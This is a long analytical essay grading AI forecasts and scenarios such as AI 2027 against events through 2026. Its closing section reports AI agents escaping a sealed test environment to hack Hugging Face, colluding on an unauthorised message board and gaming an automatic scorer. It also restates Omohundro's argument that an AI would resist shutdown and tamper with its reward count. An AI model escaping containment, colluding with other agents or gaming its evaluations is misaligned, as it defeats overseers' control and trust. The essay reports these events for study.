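A single surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. Four surprises in the same direction are much stronger evidence. The superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would occur if the results were independent, but they all depended on how fast language models improved. Participants probably made one large mistake about that, which affected all four forecasts.

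The error might have been smaller under a different format. Participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and could not revise them afterwards. Superforecasters in the IARPA tournament had been much more accurate as a question neared its closing date, largely because they could follow the news. A forecaster still working on the Olympiad question in early 2025 would surely have given it more than 2.3%. But an official planning in 2022 would have had only the 2022 forecasts.

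Participants made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating its progress. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. Adjusting every technology forecast toward slightly faster progress would therefore have made some of them less accurate.

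Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

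The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This is a problem when forecasting novel threats, because a rule of always forecasting no change can score well for years while giving every new danger a probability of zero.

The organisers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would help show whose long-run views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy up to 2025 and their beliefs about long-term risks. The 2025 results are therefore almost no help to an official choosing between the experts' 6% chance of extinction and the superforecasters' 1%.

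### Earlier contests

Forecasters had underestimated AI before. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. They expected the best score on MATH to be 12.7% by the middle of 2022, but it was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best score was 67.5%. They were nearly right about a test of recognising actions in videos.

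Forecasters were slightly too optimistic on the fourth benchmark, which measures how well an image classifier handles pictures altered to fool it. They expected a score of 70.4%, and the best system scored 66.6%. AI capabilities therefore improved faster than they expected and robustness improved slightly more slowly, and both errors would lead a planner to underestimate the danger.

A longer series of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, gave a similar result. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had settled. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, so they apparently underestimated how much progress a given amount of effort would produce.

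### A biological capability that had already arrived

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of how language models could affect biological risk. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems.

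Most of the experts thought no model would do this before 2030. When the researchers had the test run on existing models, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already seemed to have reached that level.

This mistake was more serious than a wrong forecast of a benchmark score, because the experts had linked the capability to a danger. A risk of 0.3% a year means a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years, while 1.5% a year means a 14% chance. Anyone who accepted the experts' reasoning should have moved from the lower estimate to the higher one as soon as the test result came out. The test measures knowledge, however, and someone who can answer questions about growing a virus may still fail to grow one. The experts also thought that safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders could bring the yearly risk back down to about 0.4%.

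The study also shows structured forecasting at its most useful. The experts had estimated beforehand how much a particular test result would raise the risk, so the result served as a quantified warning. Threatcasting's "flags" serve the same purpose, but nobody at the West Point workshop wrote down how much more likely an attack would be once a flag occurred.

### Have forecasters caught up?

Some have, at least on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over that year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the answers of 421 forecasters with the outcomes:

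| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score about 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
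| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey drew an unusual group of forecasters. Most had found it through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. They also had to forecast only a year ahead. Some answered after OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%, so they already knew about part of the increase they were predicting.

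The forecasters did worse on questions closer to harm. Of the benchmarks, they underestimated hacking ability the most. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risk from its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.52, no better than answering 50% each time, mostly because of the weapons question. Many forecasters had argued that a model would struggle to invent a truly new threat. They gave too little thought to the other way a model could meet OpenAI's standard, by giving real help to someone with basic training.

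The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a better guide to mainstream expert opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In the first surveys, in summer 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the main part of FrontierMath by 2030. The best score had already reached 40.7% by the end of 2025.

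The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many panellists with low estimates thought this made the earlier dates almost impossible, however good AI became. The low forecasts for 2027 and 2030 therefore reflect the prize's timetable as well as doubts about AI.

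In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. A reader objected that this was less dramatic than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had already solved three between them. That is a fair point about how much AI had improved, but the forecast was still wrong by about five years.

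The panel's more recent forecasts predict faster progress. In the spring of 2026, its members predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed. The forecasts were roughly the right size, but AI had made most of the expected progress with more than seven months left in the year.

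In 2022, superforecasters were more sceptical than experts about AI progress. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, they raised their expectation of AI's importance in 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, while experts raised theirs by 0.20. Superforecasters now expect AI to handle eight-hour tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than experts do. Forecasters still underestimate AI progress, but superforecasters, who have the best forecasting records, have corrected their estimates more than experts have.

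### What nobody asked

All of these scores depend on the questions, and organisers have mostly asked about the two ends of AI risk: test scores at one end and the death of a large part of humanity at the other. These are the main questions about danger from AI in the five projects:

| Project | Danger from AI that forecasters considered |
|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Global catastrophe or extinction by 2100 |
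| Follow-up study, 2023 | AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, by 2030 |
| AI Digest survey, 2025 | OpenAI's ratings for hacking, weapons, persuasion and autonomy |
| Biological risk study, 2025 | Epidemics that people cause with help from AI |
| Expert panel, May and June 2026 | A single event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage; global catastrophe; cybercrime losses; democracies turning authoritarian |

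Five of the eight threats used earlier to measure the West Point workshop's coverage involve AI. The questions in this table came close to two of these before they occurred: cyberattacks run largely by AI, and AI agents that attack systems on their own. They did not cover hidden instructions that hijack AI assistants, or chatbots that encourage delusions and self-harm. They first covered fraud with faked video in 2026, two years after the Arup case, and only as part of a total for all cybercrime.

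Forecasting matched two of the five threats, the same number as the 2016 workshop, whose participants had far less information. Five threats are too few to rank the methods, and the matches are loose for both. Anyone can propose a question on an open site like Metaculus, so a full count would probably show that forecasting covered more of the threats. The forecasters also gave probabilities, which the workshop did not.

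The organisers came close to asking about the danger from chatbots but left it out. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of American adults would use AI daily for companionship or emotional support, and the median expert said 15% by 2030, up from 6%. That forecast estimates the size of the market, and therefore how many people would be exposed to the danger, but nobody asked the forecasters how many users would come to harm.

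Such gaps arise partly because forecasting questions need a number that someone will publish, so that they can be settled. Benchmarks come with public scores, and the FBI reports losses from cybercrime every year, but in 2022 no agency was counting people whom a chatbot had talked into a delusion. Organisers therefore tend to avoid questions about new kinds of harm, which lack such statistics.

Forecasting questions that set a threshold for a single event can also leave out harm spread across many smaller incidents. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. If such an event happens, experts see a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance of one by then.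 They expect cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure to be the most likely causes. If a popular chatbot contributed to 200 suicides in different cities over five years, the deaths would be hard to count as one event, so the forecast could turn out false even though four times the threshold number of people had died.

Even a well-chosen question can exclude the kind of event it was meant to track, or become impossible to settle. The same panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. In the AI Digest survey, the question about persuasion could no longer be settled after OpenAI dropped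 that category from its framework.

Complicated wording can also confuse forecasters. The panel's first survey asked participants to predict what the panel itself would say in 2030, but the result is often quoted as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by that year. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these are different quantities and that many respondents probably misread the question. The institute corrected its description but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

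Researchers have tried to find better questions by asking people who disagree. In the 2023 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate was a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that humanity would never recover from, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants then looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would report AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

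In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used structured interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions about AI risk. The interviews let specialists name dangers that organisers would overlook, but they can't produce a question about a danger that none of the 24 people has thought of.

### The case for errors that people can see

In forecasters' defense, anyone can look up the 2.3% forecast and work out how wrong it was. The French Red Team's scenarios and the West Point stories have no comparable number. Known errors can also be useful, because an official who sees that forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in 2021, 2022 and 2025 can raise the next such forecast, or at least prepare for the result to come early.

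The expert panel is meant to make this kind of learning routine. Murphy and colleagues plan at least three years of monthly surveys. They pay participants partly for accuracy, using proper scoring rules, and will repeat old questions and let participants compare their records with everyone else's. They also want to learn whether the most accurate members hold different views about the long run, which the 2022 tournament couldn't establish from 38 questions. The institute has been quick to publicise bad news, and in the same post that reported its median expert's forecast, it announced that the expert was "substantially underestimating" AI progress.

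It is less clear how well people learn from one another's mistakes. The institute published the results of the 2022 tournament in September 2025, and one of the main findings was that participants had underestimated AI progress. Two months later, its expert panel began the survey in which the median expert expected progress in programming to take five years, when a few weeks would have been closer. Most of these experts had not taken part in the tournament, and people may learn more from their own bad scores than from a report about someone else's.

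## Two written AI scenarios checked against events

Most forecasters in these tournaments underestimated AI. Daniel Kokotajlo came much closer, at least on the technology, in an imagined history of the same years that he published in August 2021. He was then working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with dangers from AI. In 2025 he and four co-authors published a longer scenario, *AI 2027*. Both scenarios contain dates and some numbers, so people have been able to grade them. Together they are the best evidence that a written story can anticipate something new.

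### A history written one year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) for a workshop on short stories about how AI might develop. He wrote a history of 2022, then assumed all of it had happened and wrote 2023, and so on. He objected that most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, which isn't how real events unfold. He admitted making a lot up. Several times he kept something that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of anything more plausible.

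- **2022:** Companies turn large language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic.
- **2023:** The hype is "insane", and the biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.
- **2024:** The hype fades, the United States and China fight over chips, and governments and political campaigns use AI to change people's opinions.
- **2025:** Developers make models think for longer instead of making them bigger.
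- **2026:** AI assistants finally work, propaganda has divided the internet, and chatbots talk about their feelings.

The published story stops there. Kokotajlo also drafted part of 2027, in which AI takes over the world, but he found the takeover confusing to write and never finished, so the published version omits the gravest threat he foresaw. He later said that many readers who expected advanced AI to be more than 20 years away had thought the story seemed about right, without noticing how little time it left before such AI arrived.

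### The grades for 2022 to 2024

In February 2025 an independent evaluator on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who worry about AI, picked out 35 predictions for the first three years. The evaluator scored them on the scale that Arb Research had used for predictions by Asimov, Heinlein and Clarke.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
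| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The bottom row adds up the yearly figures. The evaluator's own totals, with eight partly correct and six wrong, come to only 33.

Accuracy fell as the story moved further from 2021, as one would expect. The change in subject matter may also have contributed, because the 2024 chapter has far more about politics and propaganda, which Kokotajlo predicted less well than technology.

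Kokotajlo made some remarkably accurate predictions. For 2023, he wrote that "revenue is high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so", though few people paid for chatbots when he made the prediction. He also expected the largest training run of 2024 to take about 5×10²⁵ calculations, more than 100 times as many as GPT-3 had needed. Epoch AI's central estimate in June 2024 was the same. The evaluator rated each of his wrong predictions at least 3 out of 5 for difficulty.

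The evaluator scored the predictions in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who published *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo less than two months later. Other people disagreed with the evaluator about particular predictions. The evaluator ranked the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the three most impressive. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier 2026), an interview with Kokotajlo, counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models. The evaluator considered the prediction that hype would fade in 2024 one of the worst, but a reader thought it was exactly right.

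As with the science fiction writers, the hit rate depends heavily on how the judge treats near misses. Kokotajlo's rate is 54% if they count as failures, 73% if they are dropped and 80% if they count as successes.

### 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a claim-by-claim score for the last two years of the story, but Collier and Kokotajlo discussed many of the claims, and *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviewed both scenarios on 1 December 2026. This table scores 11 of the main claims, mostly from what they reported.

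| Year | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Models improve by running longer before they answer | Right |
| 2025 | Researchers tempt AIs to misbehave, then argue over confusing results | Right |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | Partly: it came in 2022, and people could exploit the AI if they knew what it was |
| 2025 | AI writes most of a popular LessWrong post | Wrong, as far as Collier and Kokotajlo know |
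| 2026 | AI assistants do serious paid work | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | Right, though the real number is above a billion |
| 2026 | AI has not sped up world economic growth | Right, or nearly |
| 2026 | A new chip shortage begins after the old one has eased | Partly: the old one never eased |
| 2026 | Chatbots talk about their own pain, pleasure and desires | Partly |
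| 2026 | AI companions play video games with their users | Wrong |
| 2026 | The internet splits into territories with separate propaganda | Wrong |

Five of the 11 claims (45%) are right, almost the same share as for 2024. This count is rougher than the earlier one because the outcomes were known when the claims were chosen.

The first claim in the table is perhaps the most impressive in the essay. Kokotajlo wrote that bigger models would no longer be "what's cool", and that developers would make models run longer in "bureaucracies", meaning systems in which several AI models, or several steps by one model, pass work to one another. Today's AI agents work this way, whereas GPT-3, the best-known language model in 2021, simply produced an answer. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked himself what the "obvious next step" would be after each advance, and that he felt lucky to have got the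 exact years right.

### The propaganda that didn't arrive

Propaganda is the main threat in the essay. By 2024, Russia uses language models to produce it cheaply, and political campaigns train models on polling data to find out which articles change people's minds. Chatbots steer users towards approved opinions. By 2026, the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia each control part of the internet. A "Christian Coalition" has its own email program, social network and payment system. Polarisation has paralysed the American government.

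"I think I basically missed this," Kokotajlo told Collier. He suggested that technology companies had stopped openly siding with the left, so the right had less reason to build separate systems. Some social networks did become more partisan, notably Twitter after Elon Musk bought it, but AI was not the cause. He is still unsure how much hidden propaganda there is, since the people who run it don't publish their results.

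Collier suggested two other reasons. AI can be very persuasive in some settings, but people rarely change their core political beliefs. Developers also seem to have trouble building subtle political nudges into their models, whose political slant mostly reflects the training text. Kokotajlo found this plausible, but replied that a company steering its users skilfully would do it in a way outsiders couldn't see. He doubts that any company is doing so, because no whistleblower has reported it and the company would first have to measure whether its chatbot was changing people's minds, which is difficult.

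These are two people's impressions, not measurements, and Kokotajlo concluded only that he was "probably just wrong". Even so, anyone who used the essay to set priorities in 2021 would probably have prepared for the wrong threat.

The story also leaves out most of the AI threats that did arrive, including AI-run cyberattacks, fraud with faked video and hidden instructions that hijack assistants. The West Point workshop, held five years earlier, matched two of the five AI threats used above to compare it with forecasting questions. The story comes close to only one, chatbots that encourage delusions. Kokotajlo described a stereotype of the lonely man whose only friend is a chatbot he believes is conscious.

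One of the essay's first readers did better on cyberattacks without writing a story. In half an hour, this reader jotted down guesses for each year from 2022 to 2026. The last guess was that AI would become very good at using hacking tools and make cyberattacks faster, more powerful and easier to carry out. The reader also correctly expected AI to be able to pass the bar exam by 2023 and Musk to return to AI development that year. But the reader expected the best AI to score only about 40% on the MATH benchmark in 2024, a level that AI had passed by the middle of 2022. The reader also expected cyberattacks to cause global turmoil in 2026, which they have not done.

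### How the authors built AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose models, Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, become better and better at AI research. In 2027 AI takes over the work of human programmers and then improves itself until it is far more capable than people. In one of the two endings, companies race ahead and humanity loses control, and in the other they slow down in time.

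The five authors again wrote the story one period at a time, then threw away the finished draft and started again. They also extrapolated trends, played war games and asked experts for criticism. They published the story with numerical models of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch adapted these models and got a later median date of 2032.

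So *AI 2027* isn't a pure case of storytelling, and its authors did not all expect events to move as fast as the plot. They chose 2027 because it was the most likely year, but their median dates were later. Suppose someone gives an AI that outperforms the best programmers a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that the AI comes later or never, and the median is 2030. Lifland's median for such an AI was, in fact, 2030. Events that move more slowly than the story may therefore still match what the authors believed, but readers can see this only from the probabilities.

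### The authors' own grades

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the pace of real events with the pace in the organisation's own scenario. Overall, events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of progress in the story took roughly 18 months in reality.

The average conceals large differences:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing software, the authors expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
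- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025. The authors had expected $18 billion.
- OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the equivalent event in the story.
- The leading American company had a lead of up to two months over its closest rival. In the story the lead is three to nine months.

The result also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. The authors gave each category equal weight, which kept computing power from dominating. Giving each prediction equal weight would produce a pace of 75%, so the method they chose made them look worse.

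In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, saying that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. But they had also removed some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. SWE-bench had been one of the weakest results, so part of the increase may come from the change in the list.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent review from autumn 2025, was more favourable, putting reality only about a month behind the story. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, was more critical, saying the 65% mostly reflects benchmarks and data centres. Progress in how much AI speeds up AI developers' work, which drives the rest of the plot, was only 17% of what the authors had predicted. This gap is partly due to their later lowering their estimate of how useful AI had been when the story began.

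*AI 2027* looks better when compared with numerical forecasts of revenue. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* was also too low, putting the leading company at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion. Todd still considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. However, its $38 billion estimate is itself a numerical forecast, even though it appears in a narrative.

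### Threats that came early

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 predictions from the scenario. In April 2026 its creator, who has no connection with the scenario's authors, rated 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track and four as behind. Another 13 were "emerging", and nine were too early to test. The tracker's headline figure is 51%, the share of all 53 predictions that were confirmed, ahead or on track. The share rises to 61% if the nine that were too early to test are excluded, and to 87% if the 13 "emerging" ones are excluded as well.

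The creator noticed that most predictions about AI capabilities were late, while those about security and government were often early. This is the most relevant finding for anyone who wants warnings. These are some of the scenario's claims about dangers and safety:

| Date in the story | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | An AI trained to write code is also a good hacker | In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software flaws |
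| Late 2025 | AI could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons | OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their risk ratings in 2025 |
| Late 2025 | Chatbots no longer produce outbursts as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 without prompting | In July 2025 Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of users' prompts |
| Mid-2026 | China brings its AI companies together in one national project | Its main companies were still competing in December 2026 |
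| January 2027 | An AI that escaped might be able to survive and copy itself | Mythos broke out of a restricted test environment when researchers told it to try, but did not copy itself |
| May 2027 | OpenBrain sidelines or fires people sympathetic to AI safety | In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and a judge blocked the decision |

The hacking claim is the best of these. *AI 2027* predicted that hacking ability would come as a side effect of learning to code. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Anthropic's engineers explained Mythos's hacking ability in almost the same way. *AI 2027* named a danger, gave its cause and put an approximate date on it. Few of the scenario exercises described earlier did all three.

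It is less clear whether Mythos arrived early. The tracker matches it with Agent-2, which appears in the story in early 2027, so Mythos seems to have come most of a year early. But Agent-1 is already good at hacking in the story's late 2025, and by that comparison Mythos was several months late. The result depends on which date the judge picks, as it would for any story that mentions the same danger at several stages.

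The tracker's creator concludes that risks are arriving before the capabilities that should produce them. A simpler explanation is that the benchmarks were poor measures of dangerous capabilities. A model that can find thousands of serious software flaws is very capable, regardless of its SWE-bench score.

Some of the other matches are loose. In the story, a company pushes out individual employees, whereas in reality a government department tried to exclude a whole company after a dispute over the company's safety rules. FutureSearch sees the same political logic in both, but a reader could easily find a different passage in the story to match almost any quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. FutureSearch acknowledges that a story's accuracy is hard to measure. Despite the parallels, its author moved the forecast for superhuman programmers by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

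The story did better on biological risk than forecasters in the AI Digest survey, who had given only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for weapons risk. But the story's claim was less of a leap than it seems, because in February 2025, two months before the story came out, OpenAI had publicly warned that its models were close to giving beginners meaningful help with biological threats.

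The largest political miss in *AI 2027* so far concerns China. Its section on mid-2026 is titled "China Wakes Up", and Lifland and colleagues concede that this has not happened. On the Manifold prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, traders at one point gave a 9% chance to the nationalisation of Chinese AI research and a 70% chance to OpenBrain meeting a revenue target. The traders had the advantage of following the news after the story came out, but their prices did separate a weak claim from a strong one, whereas the story presents both as events that happen.

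### Was it the story or the author?

Kokotajlo's impressive record doesn't show that other people should write stories to find threats. He had studied AI closely for years before 2021 and later worked at OpenAI. He also forecasts with numbers, as does Lifland, one of the most successful forecasters in tournament competition. When people like them have a good record, it could come from their knowledge, their habit of using probabilities, the story form or all three.

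The numbers in the 2021 essay came mostly from trends. Kokotajlo took his estimates of computing costs from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's numerical forecasts, with some adjustments. He has called the trends and models the "skeleton" and the story "flesh on those bones". He has also recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic found the essay about right in 2021. Its predictions therefore seem to have been close to the ordinary opinion of a small, well-informed group, though they looked prophetic to outsiders.

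Nardo finds that the technical claims in both scenarios mostly held up, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. The scenarios therefore did worst where storytelling ought to help most, because there is no trend line to extend and a writer has to imagine how people will react. But politics may be harder to predict by any method, and nobody has scored numerical forecasts of the same political claims, so this doesn't prove that narrative was useless there.

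Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024, allows a rough comparison. Aschenbrenner had also worked at OpenAI and relied on trends in computing power, but he wrote an argument rather than a story. A scorecard from mid-2026, written with a lot of help from an AI model, covers eight of his main predictions. Three were on track: the growth of AI's abilities, the growth of computing power and efficiency, and huge investment. Two were open, and two were too early to judge. One had clearly failed. He expected freely available models to fall far behind, but the best Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the leaders.

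*How did Leo do?*, an evaluation from March 2026, instead names revenue as his clearest miss. He had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by the middle of 2026, and the best figure at the time was $60 billion. The evaluator softened the wording after a reader objected that the gap was less than a factor of two and that months remained. By July, according to Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined annual rate of $100 billion, so whether the prediction missed depends on whether one adds the companies' revenues together.

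Eight predictions are too few for a precise comparison, and different people graded each man's predictions. But like Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner predicted technology well and the behavior of companies and countries less well, and he did so without writing a story.

People read the 2021 essay today because it turned out well, and this selection effect is another reason for caution. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* did much to make the essay famous with the line "He got it all right", followed by a list of exceptions. Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, also co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had hoped that others at the workshop and elsewhere would write their own futures. Some did, but no one seems to have published a grading of them as a group.

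Suppose 50 equally informed people each wrote a scenario with 35 claims, and each claim had a 40% chance of coming true. About three of them (6%) would get at least 19 claims right by luck. Claims about AI progress tend to succeed or fail together, which would raise that number above three. Nobody knows the real numbers, so it would help to see the other scenarios.

Failed predictions get less attention than successful ones, but they are easy to find when somebody keeps a list. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades forecasts by many people, includes one that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%. Most of the forecasts it grades are single claims rather than scenarios.

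*AI 2027* is better evidence in this respect because it was famous from the start and its authors promised to check it. But the most detailed grades come from those same authors. They have published unflattering results, and outsiders can check most of the numbers, but the authors chose which predictions to count, how to combine them and when to retire old ones.

They also use the scenario to make forecasts. If reality seems to be following the story at 75% of its speed, they estimate that AI will take over programming in mid-2027. At 60%, the estimate is early 2028. This works only if events follow the same path as the story. In the story, China centralises its AI companies, and if that never happens, adjusting the speed can't correct for it.

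Numerical forecasts are also easier to revise than written scenarios. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, as new evidence came in. *AI 2027* still places automated programming in early 2027.

Kokotajlo's best argument for stories is that writing one made him ask questions he would otherwise have missed. He calls narrative a complement to ordinary forecasting and accepts that a detailed story is much less likely to come true than a few specific claims. His example is his section on "chatbot class consciousness". Once he had imagined millions of people asking chatbots about their feelings, he had to work out what the chatbots would answer and who would decide those answers. He told Collier that hardly anyone was asking these questions in 2021 and that he thought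 of them only because the story had reached that point.

He had less success with the answer. In the story, companies let chatbots talk about their feelings because users find denials boring. In October 2023 he reversed this prediction, expecting a few large companies to keep their chatbots quiet on the subject. After Anthropic published a constitution describing the character it wanted its Claude models to have, he wondered whether his original prediction had been right.

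## AI harms that arrived, and who had described them first

The records so far compare predictions with later events. Another approach is to start with harms that have happened and look for whoever described each one first. This adds technical research as a third source of warning, alongside scenario exercises and forecasts. Engineers and scientists often notice a danger while building or testing a system, without writing a story or stating a probability.

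Some earlier descriptions are very loose, so it matters whether they said who or what would do the damage, how, and to whom.

### The four harms

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models found a previously unknown flaw in software at the edge of their sealed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised.

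The second harm is delusions and suicides linked to chatbots. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of talking to a chatbot, and since 2024 several American families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of their children. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though ChatGPT did not necessarily cause them.

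Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the third harm. In September 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used its Claude model against about 30 companies and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* records that this work ranged from finding weaknesses to stealing passwords and data.

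The fourth harm is fraud with a cloned voice or face. In 2019 criminals imitated the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded the head of a British energy firm to send them €220,000. In 2024 criminals used a video call full of faked colleagues to defraud Arup of about a hundred times as much.

### AI that breaks out of a test

In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro told a conference in Memphis that even a chess-playing AI could be dangerous. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, starts from the machine's goal and works out what would help to achieve it. The machine can't win games while it is switched off, so it will resist being switched off. Extra computing power would help it win, so it will try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. If its designers put up barriers, it will try to get around them. Omohundro also described how it might cheat.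 If its goal is to raise an internal count of games won, it can change the count without playing chess.

Parts of this closely match the events of 2026. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation, the message board began with an agent that had concluded it could not solve its task legitimately. About 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

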